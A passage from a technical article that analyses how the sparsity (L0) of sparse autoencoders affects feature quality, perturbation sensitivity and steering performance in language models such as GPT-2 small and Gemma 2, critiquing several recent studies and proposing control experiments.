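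The number of features could cause a similar problem. A commenter on the earlier post asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features, most of them rare or unimportant. The reply was that L0 depends on how many features are active at once, which should still be small. The experiment with 25 latents shows that the best L0 also depends on how many features the dictionary can hold, so the "correct" L0 for a real SAE is at most a property of one dictionary size on one set of activations.

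### Choosing L0 by description length

Another approach is to ask which SAE gives the shortest description of the activations. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) had already applied this principle, minimum description length, to sparse coding. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. A description has to specify which latents are active and how strongly, so for a dictionary of D latents it needs at most about

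L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token, where B is the number of bits for each activation's strength. With an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this gives about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 activation at the same precision would take 5,376.

Gao and colleagues raised the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation and an L0 of 1. For texts of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this dictionary needs 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are more than 1,405, so either one supports the conclusion that the sparsest dictionary doesn't need the fewest bits, because identifying one latent among so many takes a lot of them.

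They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had an intermediate L0, and its latents resembled pen strokes. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments. Sparser ones had latents that looked like whole digits, so here too the sparsest SAEs did not break the data into reusable parts.

Description length and the toy models can give different answers about which latents are good. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three: A without B, B without A, and both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0 and the same reconstruction error. Counting only the bits needed to record which latents are active, it takes slightly more than the two-latent version if A and B are independent (0.954 per input against 0.938),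 but fewer if they occur together on 8% of inputs (0.685 against 0.938). Description length favours a combined latent when two concepts are strongly correlated, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would count that latent as a mixture of two true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that description length can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because the method compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and at a fixed size the error changes with L0. They mention one more alternative, the approximate feature activation SAE, which adds latents for each input until their combined length is close to the length of the activation. Its L0 doesn't have to be set directly, but it has another setting that may influence L0, and in practice it seems to activate many more latents than researchers usually consider workable.

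## Why sparser autoencoders could have stronger directions

There are at least four candidate explanations for Lee and Heimersheim's finding that GPT-2 small responds more strongly to the directions of sparser SAEs:

- The directions of a sparser SAE may lie closer to the axes along which activations vary most. Lee suggests this in the forum version.
- They may be mixtures that have absorbed part of a feature to which the model is especially sensitive.
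- They may be closer to real features, as the error-correction account would suggest.
- The directions may be no different, but latents with weak effects may have dropped out of the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a low L0 causes mixing in toy models, and Braun and colleagues' tables show that sparser SAEs have fewer alive latents. We infer that either fact could lead to a stronger effect on outputs, but they did not draw this inference themselves.

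### The mean effect of a short push

Take one token position with activation x, and move the activation by δ. Because the KL has its minimum at δ = 0, its slope there is zero and the effect of a short push is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGₓδ, where Gₓ = JᵀHJ

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give a proof. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how the final layer's activation changes with x. H shows how the prediction changes with the final activation. The model scores each vocabulary token i by the dot product of that activation with a vector wᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities pᵢ, so

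H = Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the wᵢ weighted by probability. The layers between x and the output are curved, but this adds nothing to the quadratic term. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains, their curvature enters multiplied by the slope of the KL, which is zero.

Setting δ = αd and averaging over tokens gives ½α² dᵀGd, where G is the average of Gₓ. Uncertain predictions contribute the most to this average. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. If the experimenter adds the same direction at every position, the formula is the same, except that J sums the derivatives with respect to all those positions.

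To test a dictionary, Lee and Heimersheim drew latents at random. Since dᵀGd equals tr(G ddᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the mean over latents is

mean KL ≈ ½α² tr(GM)

where M is the average of ddᵀ over the latents tested. M records only how the directions are spread over activation space. For any axis u, uᵀMu is their average squared component along u.

We therefore can't tell from the mean KL of short pushes whether individual latents match features. Suppose a model has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and G = diag(4, 1), so the model is four times as sensitive to the first. A dictionary of these two directions has scores dᵀGd of 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. A dictionary of the equal mixtures (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 matches neither feature, but both its directions score 2.5, so the mean is the same. M is half the identity matrix in both cases. Likewise,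 rotating a complete set of 768 perpendicular directions in GPT-2 small doesn't change their mean score.

### How well the formula fits real models

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared the quadratic formula with measured KL in 99 cases across 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. He also ran 303 ablations of active SAE latents in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Ranking the ablations by the formula gave a rank correlation of 0.997 with measured KL, compared with 0.896 for ranking them by the latents' activations alone. These predictions used the sensitivity at each token, not the average G.

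The effect of a dictionary's spread depends on how uneven G is. Wang and colleagues computed Gₓ exactly for GPT-2 small in 100 contexts. At layer 6, where Lee and Heimersheim worked, its median effective rank was 28.6, whereas equal sensitivity in every direction would give 768. As a rough approximation, if all the sensitivity lay in 29 equally sensitive directions, an isotropic dictionary would have 3.8% of its squared length in those directions, and a dictionary with 7.6% would have twice the mean effect. A shift in the dictionary too small to notice in most measurements could therefore produce a clear ordering.

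Averaging over tokens may even out some of this, because different texts may have different sensitive directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions once averaged over tokens. If it were uniform across every direction, tr(GM) would be the same for every dictionary. Differences in spread then couldn't explain the L0 ordering for short pushes, and there would be no reason for cov-random mixtures to have a larger effect than isotropic directions at those lengths. The paper's result is compatible with that larger effect if "dimensions" means individual coordinates. For example, a sensitivity matrix with 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 elsewhere is equally sensitive along its two coordinates, but four times as sensitive along (1, 1) as along (1, −1).

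*Shaped SAEs* (2026) gives some evidence that the unevenness remains after averaging. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small number of directions account for most of the averaged Jacobian's effect on the final layer. This is not quite the same as G, because averaging the Jacobian first lets effects of opposite sign cancel.

### Where the formula fails

The quadratic form is reliable only for short pushes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the true KL can be higher or lower. For example, if the only two possible tokens start at equal probability and a push changes the difference between their scores by 10, the quadratic form gives 12.5, but the true KL is 4.3. If they start at 99% and 1% and the push changes the difference by 5 in favour of the unlikely token, the quadratic form gives 0.12, but the true KL is 0.86.

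Lee and Heimersheim's pushes went up to a length of 101, and there is no reason to trust the predicted values at that length. The predicted ranking of directions may be more accurate than the values. In a synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps that were, at the median, at least 80 times longer than the length for which they can guarantee the formula. The direction predicted to be least disruptive still had a cosine of at least 0.997 with the one that actually was. In Picozzi's experiments with real models, the formula also predicted how many times more one kind of steering direction would disturb the output than another. The measured ratio was 92% of the predicted ratio for the smallest of three interventions and 76% for the largest.

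The average also factors into G and M only if the choice of direction doesn't depend on the token. Suppose half of all tokens have a sensitivity of diag(4, 0) and half have diag(0, 4), so the average is diag(2, 2). A direction picked at random from the two axes then scores 2 on average, while one picked to suit each token scores 4. The set of latents that stay inactive throughout a sequence depends only weakly on the text, so the formula should work fairly well for them. It doesn't cover active latents or reconstruction errors, whose directions depend on the activation itself. Lee and Heimersheim found the same L0 ordering for both, which tr(GM) can't explain without further assumptions.

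### Closer to the high-variance axes

An SAE that can use only a few latents per token reduces its error most by using them for directions along which activations are large. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which an activation has one stable component and further variation spread over many perpendicular directions. For instance, if the stable component has length 3 and 16 other components each have length 1, a TopK SAE that can use one latent keeps only the stable component, even though the others make up 64% of the squared length. The analysis takes the directions as given, so it shows which ones a sparse SAE would use but not how training would change them.

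Lee's suggestion also requires the model to be more sensitive along high-variance axes. The larger effect of cov-random mixtures than isotropic directions at layer 6 supports this, but several other measurements are evidence against it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small's final layer, pushes along the eight directions of greatest variance moved the output one-fifth as much as random pushes. No later layers process the change there, so the result may differ at layer 6.

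*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in ten instruction-tuned models, the direction of the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, at 85.4° to 87.8° on open-ended prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to any given axis. The reported angles are, if anything, slightly smaller than chance would produce.

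The first position of each text complicates any measurement of variance. Braun and colleagues found that its activation has a length of about 3,000 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, while the earlier estimate puts a typical activation at roughly 58. In a text of 128 tokens, the first position would account for about 95% of the total squared length. This may be why *Variance Is Not Importance* finds 90% of GPT-2's variance after block 3 in two directions. A dictionary could lie close to such high-variance directions without lying close to the directions that matter at other positions.

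### Mixtures that include a sensitive feature

Mixing can make a latent's direction stronger while making it a worse match for its feature. Take G = diag(4, 1) again. A latent that matches the second feature exactly, (0, 1), scores 1. If it absorbs half a unit of the first feature, its direction becomes (0.5, 1), which has a squared length of 1.25. Rescaled to unit length, it scores

(4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/1.25 = 1.6

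The model responds 60% more strongly to the mixture than to the correct direction. The direction (−0.5, 1) also scores 1.6, so negative mixing has the same effect here. The two signs give different scores if the model's responses to the two features interact. With an off-diagonal entry of 0.5 in G, the positive mixture scores 2.0 and the negative one 1.2.

But mixing doesn't always raise the mean. If the latent for the first feature also absorbs half a unit of the second, its score drops from 4 to 3.4, and the mean over both latents stays at 2.5. The mean rises only if the features that spread into other latents are more sensitive than the ones they dilute. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model, one shared feature leaked into the latents for four others. Suppose each of those four latents absorbs half a unit of the shared feature, and the four other features each have a sensitivity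 of 1. If the shared feature has a sensitivity of 4, the mean score over the five latents rises from 1.6 to 2.08. If it has a sensitivity of 0.25, the mean falls from 0.85 to 0.73. Nobody knows which case is closer to GPT-2, because its features are unknown.

Braun and colleagues' SAEs show a possible sign of mixing. Within each type of SAE, they report that the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour rises as the sparsity penalty increases and fewer latents stay alive. They call this surprising, since fewer directions have more room to spread out, and suggest that sparsity or the quality of the output matters more than the number of latents. They also describe the rise as a sign of less feature splitting, although elsewhere they take higher similarity as a sign of more splitting. Latents that share part of the same feature would become more similar, but so would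 latents that moved towards the high-variance axes for any other reason.

These two explanations overlap. A common, strong feature contributes a lot of variance, so latents that absorb it also move towards a high-variance axis. Mixing could be why the directions of sparser autoencoders lie closer to high-variance axes.

### Closer to features, with thresholds in reach

A more favourable possible explanation is that latents match features better at lower L0. On the error-correction account, a push has an effect once it moves some feature reading past a threshold. A push of length α along a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature changes the reading by only 0.6α, so it has to be about 1.7 times as long as a push along the feature itself to reach the same threshold. If latents do match features better at lower L0, their directions should leave the activation plateau sooner and have a higher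 mean KL at intermediate lengths.

Unlike the other explanations, this one depends on how well each latent matches a feature. It applies only to pushes long enough to cross thresholds, so it can't explain an ordering that already exists at very short lengths. Picozzi's ablations suggest that thresholds have little influence at the lengths where latents normally act, because a formula without thresholds ranked the effects almost perfectly. But Lee and Heimersheim's pushes add absent features, so they may cross thresholds that ablations don't.

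The toy models also count against this explanation, because the latents matched the features less well when the L0 was too low. The explanation would still be plausible if even the sparsest GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 above the right value for their dictionary.

### A different set of latents

The sample of latents also changes with L0. The first four columns of the table give Braun and colleagues' figures for local SAEs. Dividing L0 by the number of alive latents gives the share of tokens on which the average alive latent is active.

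| Layer | λ | L0 | Alive latents | Average share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 4 | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.10% |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.27% |
| 6 | 6 | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 6 | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.49% |
| 10 | 10 | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.27% |

At all three layers, the sparser SAE has fewer alive latents, and its average alive latent is active on fewer tokens. Its latents therefore don't seem to be more general, if general latents are those that activate often. There could still be a few very common latents that don't show up in the average, but the average doesn't support the idea that sparse dictionaries have stronger directions because their latents are broader.

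The loss of weak latents could raise the mean KL by at most 24% between the two SAEs at layer 6. The mean would rise by this much, a factor of 26/21, if the sparser SAE's 21,000 latents were all among the denser SAE's 26,000, with the same directions, and the 5,000 missing ones had no effect. This limit holds at every perturbation length because KL is never negative. At layer 2 the limit is 128%. Comparing the limit for layer 6 with the gap between Lee and Heimersheim's curves would show whether the change in the sample could be enough to explain the gap, but they don't give the gap as a number.

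### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest check, which needs no new SAEs, is to estimate tr(GM) for each dictionary by dividing the mean KL at very short lengths by ½α². If sparser dictionaries have higher estimates, the spread of their directions is enough to produce the ordering at those lengths. If the ordering appears only at longer lengths, thresholds become a more likely cause.

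An experimenter could control for variance by pairing latents from a sparse and a dense SAE so that activations, excluding the first position, have the same variance along both directions, and then comparing the KL within pairs. Pairing latents by how often they activate would control for frequency. It would also test for mixing, because in the toy models a low L0 damaged the latents for common features most. If mixing is the cause, the KL gap between sparse and dense SAEs should be widest among the latents that activate most often.

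Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models, including GPT-2 small. He tried to predict in advance how consistent each latent's effect would be across texts and how much it would disturb other latents. A set of predictors that included decoder geometry did better than frequency alone. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how crowded the dictionary was around the latent. This suggests that geometry matters more than frequency, but Duan didn't vary L0, and neither of his main outcomes measures the overall size of the effect.

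Matching the number of alive latents would require new training runs. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of alive latents without much worsening the trade-off between L0 and the model's loss, up to a limit. Starting with a smaller dictionary also reduces the number. Either method could produce a denser SAE with as many alive latents as a sparser one. Changing the learning rate is less convenient, because high values made L0 rise slowly during training.

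A further control replaces the latents with random directions that have the same spread. Summing all n decoder vectors with random signs and dividing by √n gives a random vector v whose average vvᵀ is exactly M. For short pushes, these vectors must have the same mean KL as the latents. For longer pushes, any advantage of the latents must come from something other than M, such as a match with real features.

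The table shows what each explanation predicts for the L0 ordering under each control.

| Control | High-variance axes | Mixing | Closer to features | Weak latents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance along the directions | Disappears | Shrinks if the shared features have high variance | Remains | Remains unless the lost latents had low variance |
| Equal activation frequency | Remains | Remains, most clearly for common latents | Remains | Shrinks if the lost latents differed in frequency |
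| Equal number of alive latents | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears or shrinks |
| Random directions with the same M, longer pushes | Remains | Remains | Disappears or shrinks | Remains |

Matching on variance may not distinguish mixing from a general shift towards high-variance axes, since it could remove the ordering in both cases. A toy model with known features and a known G would help, because a researcher could train SAEs on it at several values of L0 and check whether tr(GM) rises as the latents get worse. Lee mentions toy models as a possible next step for these experiments.

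## Steering experiments that vary L0 in larger models

In GPT-2 small, the directions of sparser SAEs change the model's predictions more. But people who steer a model usually want a particular change, such as an answer that mentions baseball and still answers the question, and a bigger effect on predictions doesn't necessarily produce it. Since 2024, several groups have compared SAEs of different L0 on tests that better measure this, mostly on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. None found that lower L0 reliably gives better steering.

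### How far the effect of a latent spreads

An early experiment on GPT-2 small measured the spread of a latent's effect instead of its size. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 and ablated active latents one at a time. They recorded how much the score of each vocabulary entry (its logit) changed, at the ablated token and the ones after it, for 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. For the resulting list of N changes vᵢ, the spread is

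(Σᵢ |vᵢ|)² / (N Σᵢ vᵢ²)

This equals 1 if every entry changes by the same amount and 1/N if only one entry changes. Doubling all the changes leaves it the same, so a longer ablation doesn't automatically get a higher value.

The SAE latents had a spread of 10–14%. Ablating single coordinates of the residual stream gave a spread of about 60%, close to the 64% (2/π) expected from normally distributed random changes. The effects of latents are therefore fairly concentrated, although 10–14% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens.

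The spread shrank as k increased, until the trend reversed at k = 512, not far below the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Over most of the range, sparser SAEs therefore had latents with more diffuse effects. Together with Lee and Heimersheim's result, this suggests that the directions of sparser SAEs change GPT-2's predictions more but less selectively, as one would expect of latents that mix several features. This evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in layer, SAE type and intervention.

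### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, has two tests of selective control. In the first, spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to recognise people's professions from texts in which profession and gender are correlated, so it relies partly on gender. The experimenter then ablates the latents most closely associated with gender and checks whether the classifier does better on texts in which the two are uncorrelated. The second, RAVEL, tests whether the experimenter can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing the model's answers about the entity's other attributes.

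Wang and colleagues ran both tests of selective control on the 90 SAEs they trained to compare interpretability with steering. The latents were easiest to interpret at low L0, but results on both tests improved at moderate L0. In one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 3B, these results levelled off or became less reliable at the highest L0s. The L0 that makes latents easiest to describe is therefore not necessarily the best for changing a single attribute.

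Neither test moves the activations by a fixed distance, so neither repeats Lee and Heimersheim's measurement. They do show that a sparser dictionary doesn't necessarily make steering more precise.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

Wang and colleagues' main experiment covers Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained five types of SAE (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) at six L0 values, from about 50 to about 820. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens of activations from one middle layer. They scored each SAE on interpretability and steering, averaging both scores over the same 100 randomly chosen latents.

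For the interpretability score, a language model reads 15 short passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. It then predicts which of 14 new passages also activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. Ten of the 14 passages are random stretches of 21 tokens, which are more likely to activate the latent at higher L0. At an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens, so about 6% of random passages would contain an activation if activations were independent. At an L0 of 820, about 66% would. Wang and colleagues ignore activations below 1% of the latent's maximum, which lowers both figures, but the task still changes with L0, so part of the fall in interpretability may come from the test itself.

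For the steering score, they used five instructions to choose the best of the six strengths for each latent, then scored the texts that the model wrote for five other instructions. Each of the judge's three ratings is 0, 1 or 2, so their harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. The average score was 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.171 for Qwen, so about 83% or more of each model's steered texts were rated 0 on at least one of the three. Some of the latents' descriptions would be hard to satisfy in any text, such as the word "from" in contexts of distance or deviation.

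Scores this low are also noisy. Each SAE's score comes from 500 texts, five per latent. If the texts that pass average 1.2, a score of 0.133 has a standard error of about 0.02 when all the texts vary independently, and about 0.04 when the five texts for a latent pass or fail together. The ranking of SAEs with similar scores is therefore partly due to chance, which weakens any correlation with interpretability.

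Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank coefficient τ to measure how well the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings agreed. τ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steered better, minus the share in which it steered worse. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). The table gives the results for the 15 SAEs at each L0, which form 105 pairs.

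| L0 | τ with steering score | Pairs in the same order | p-value | τ with gain from selecting latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 81 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 71 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 62 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 62 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 41 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 50 | 0.85 | −0.01 |

If there were no real association, τ across 15 SAEs would fall between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. Only the value at an L0 of 50 lies outside this range, and it would remain significant after a correction for six tests. Each value at the higher L0s is compatible with zero, although τ appears to decline in an orderly way as L0 rises from 50 to 520.

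The association at an L0 of 50 could also reflect differences between the models. Each group of 15 contains five SAEs from each model, so 75 of the 105 pairs compare SAEs trained on different models. If Qwen's SAEs were both easier to interpret and better at steering, they would raise τ even if interpretability made no difference within any one model. The scoring method may also account for part of the association, because the judge checks the steered texts for the concept in the latent's description. A latent with a wrong description will tend to score poorly on both interpretability and steering, however well its direction works.

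These correlations don't show whether steering gets better or worse as L0 changes. A τ of 0.54 means that among SAEs with an L0 of 50, the more interpretable ones tended to steer better. SAEs at that L0 could still steer worse on average than those at an L0 of 320. Wang and colleagues compare average steering scores across models and SAE types, but not across L0.

When they held the type of SAE fixed and let L0 vary, τ was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the five types and −0.20 for Gated SAEs. Interpretability was highest at low L0, so the positive values are an indirect hint that steering was also somewhat better there. But each group also mixes the three models, and 108 of its 153 pairs compare SAEs from different models.

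### Selecting latents by their effect on confidence

Most randomly chosen latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to identify those that steer well. They prompted the model with "From my experience," amplified one latent at a time with a factor of 10, and measured the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. They treated latents that changed this value a lot in either direction as candidates for steering.

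The change in token confidence resembles the effect size in the GPT-2 experiment but can differ from it. In the invented example of the ship, both the short and the longer push along direction A lower the highest probability from 0.70 to 0.50, so both change the confidence measure by 0.34. Yet the KL of the longer push is more than seven times that of the short one, because the longer push also changes which token is most likely. The push along B makes the model more confident, so the measure changes by −0.21.

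The table compares the average steering scores with those from selecting latents by output score, an earlier criterion which favours latents that promote the tokens their directions point towards.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

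Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. Gains calculated from the averages in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs, which would give a lot of weight to SAEs with low baseline scores.

The comparison may also favour the new criterion. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs, from the single top latent in each direction to the top fifth, and kept the subset that steered best. Picking the best of several subsets raises the steering score even when the ranking is random. When they selected latents by output score, they used a subset of the same size but apparently did not search for the best cut-off for that ranking.

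Even so, scores were more than double those from using all 100 latents, so a latent's effect on the output probably helps identify good steering directions within a dictionary. The selection experiment doesn't show whether a dictionary with stronger directions on average is better for steering, because it only compares latents from the same dictionary.

Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappears after the selection. Across all 90 SAEs, τ falls to −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.202 to 0.067. But this τ measures the correlation between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, rather than the steering score itself.

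Percentage gains can hide an association between interpretability and steering performance. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30, a 200% gain, and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.50, a 150% gain. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, despite its smaller percentage gain. The near-zero τ therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict the percentage gain from selection. It remains open whether interpretability predicts how well the selected latents steer.

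### Steering at an L0 of about 10

Wang and colleagues took their steering test from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. On AxBench, simple methods such as prompting steered much better than SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that this result depended partly on which latents Wu and colleagues used and how they labelled them.

AxBench used SAEs with fairly high L0s because those were the ones with ready-made descriptions on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the sparsest Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had an L0 of about 11 at layer 17 and about 10 at layer 32.

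Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the latents with the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They counted a latent as detecting a tag in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They then scored how well each latent's detections matched the tags, using an F1 score corrected for how common each tag is. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with a very low output score, and took the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They tuned these settings on seven of the forums at layer 32, so the results at layer 17 and from the other four forums are a fairer test.

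To steer, they fixed a latent's activation at a chosen value on every token. They tried 20 values, from 100 to 575, and picked the best for each latent by cross-validation over 20 instructions. They say AxBench used a single value for all latents.

In several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. For example, with an "alcohol" latent switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. This response scored 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy". The judge gave that text a concept rating of 0, although hypertrophy is a result of strength training, so some low ratings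 may be the judge's mistake.

Better labels account for part of the improvement, because AxBench's judge rates outputs for the concept in the label, and a latent with the wrong label can't pass. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so the procedure also finds latents that are easier to steer with.

Jørgensen and Hansen also ran the procedure on SAEs with higher L0, and sparsity seemed to make little difference to the steering scores. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues' correlations, which they interpret as showing that low L0 is important. The two results don't really conflict, because Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well latents steer, while Wang and colleagues measured how well interpretability predicts steering performance.

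For each SAE and forum, the procedure keeps the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. A dictionary could contain many bad latents and still have 50 good ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about a typical latent at either L0. The result may also depend on the model, since Jørgensen and Hansen didn't get good results when they tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope SAEs.

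### Effect per unit length and best achievable steering

Lee and Heimersheim used the same perturbation length for every direction, whereas AxBench scores each direction at a strength chosen to suit it. Choosing strengths this way can hide the pattern that Lee and Heimersheim found. If one direction needs a perturbation half as long as another to produce the same changes, the experimenter will choose half the strength for it, and both will get the same steering score.

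A direction is better for steering if it produces more of the wanted change for a given amount of disturbance. If a push of length α strengthens the target concept by tα and causes a KL divergence of ½gα², where t and g are constants for each direction, and the text stays acceptable up to a KL divergence of K, then the longest usable push is √(2K/g), which strengthens the concept by t√(2K/g). For a given K, the largest achievable gain is therefore proportional to t/√g, so a larger g reduces it when t is fixed. The table gives three invented directions.

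| Direction | t | g | KL at length 1 | Length at which KL is 0.5 | Concept gain at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a test at equal length, like the one on GPT-2, A and C score similarly and B scores lower. In a steering test where the strength can be chosen freely, A and B score similarly and C scores lower. If lower L0 mostly turned directions like B into directions like A, the KL at equal length would rise but the steering scores would stay the same. That would reconcile Lee and Heimersheim's finding with the small effect of sparsity in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment.

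If lower L0 makes directions stronger by mixing in other features, it should also make steering worse. In the earlier example of two features with sensitivities of 4 and 1, a latent for the second feature that absorbs half a unit of the first has 60% more effect at equal length. But its component along its own feature falls to 0.89, so t/√g drops from 1 to 0.89/√1.6, or 0.71. The latent can therefore produce only 71% as much of the intended change before it disturbs the model too much.

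The cancellation works only if the experimenter tries a wide enough range of strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen's largest value is 5.75 times their smallest, which can compensate for differences of up to about 33-fold in the KL of short pushes. This estimate builds on the quadratic formula, so it is only a rough guide for long pushes. Wang and colleagues scale their strengths to each latent's activations, which tend to be stronger in sparser SAEs, so latents in those SAEs could get longer pushes as well as more sensitive directions. The best strength might then be lower than any they tried.

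If the GPT-2 pattern holds in Gemma 2 9B, the best steering strength should be lower for latents of sparser SAEs, even where the steering scores are equal. Anyone who already has steering results at several L0s could check this by comparing the chosen strengths, without running the model again.

### Thirteen Gemma Scope autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of steering performance with L0. The researchers steered models back towards refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They compared the latents' activations on the words of a harmful request when it stood alone and when it was part of a jailbreak. During generation, they shifted the latents that differed most consistently towards their values for the request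 alone.

They repeated this with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of different L0 to see whether properties of the SAE mattered, and plotted each SAE's gain in safety against its loss of knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The SAEs showed the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but neither L0 nor reconstruction error had a consistent monotonic relation with the balance of safety and usefulness. They think it matters more whether an SAE happens to have useful directions for the task at that layer, though they still expect very poor reconstruction or heavily mixed latents to make steering worse.

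The 13 SAEs come from three groups, one for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. With so few SAEs in each group, a moderate effect of L0 could easily go unnoticed. If an intermediate L0 works best, as the toy models suggest, that effect wouldn't show up as a monotonic relation either.

The method also makes L0 less important than it would be for steering with a single latent. It often needs tens or hundreds of latents, and because the decoder is linear, shifting them all amounts to adding one fixed vector:

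v = α Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ

Δᵢ is the average difference in latent i's activation between the plain request and the jailbreak, and the sum runs over the selected latents. If the sum included every latent, v would be α times the difference between the two average reconstructions. Any SAE that reconstructs that difference well would then give nearly the same vector, whatever its L0 and even if its individual latents were mixtures. Selecting fewer latents makes the individual directions matter more, but errors in some of them can still cancel. The experiment is therefore good evidence that L0 is a poor guide to performance on this task, but weaker evidence about the quality of single feature directions.

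### Sparse codes compared with dense ones

Sparsity may influence the side effects of steering more than how well steering works. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) studied these side effects in Qwen3 4B, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to find paths through small text-based grids with walls, then steered them towards short, safe or long paths. A program can check whether each path is valid and meets its target.

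They trained a separate autoencoder for every attention head on its queries, the vectors the head uses to look for information at other positions. For each kind of path, they averaged the latent activations over example solutions to get a prototype. To steer the model, they changed the latent activations step by step to bring them closer to the target prototype relative to the other prototypes.

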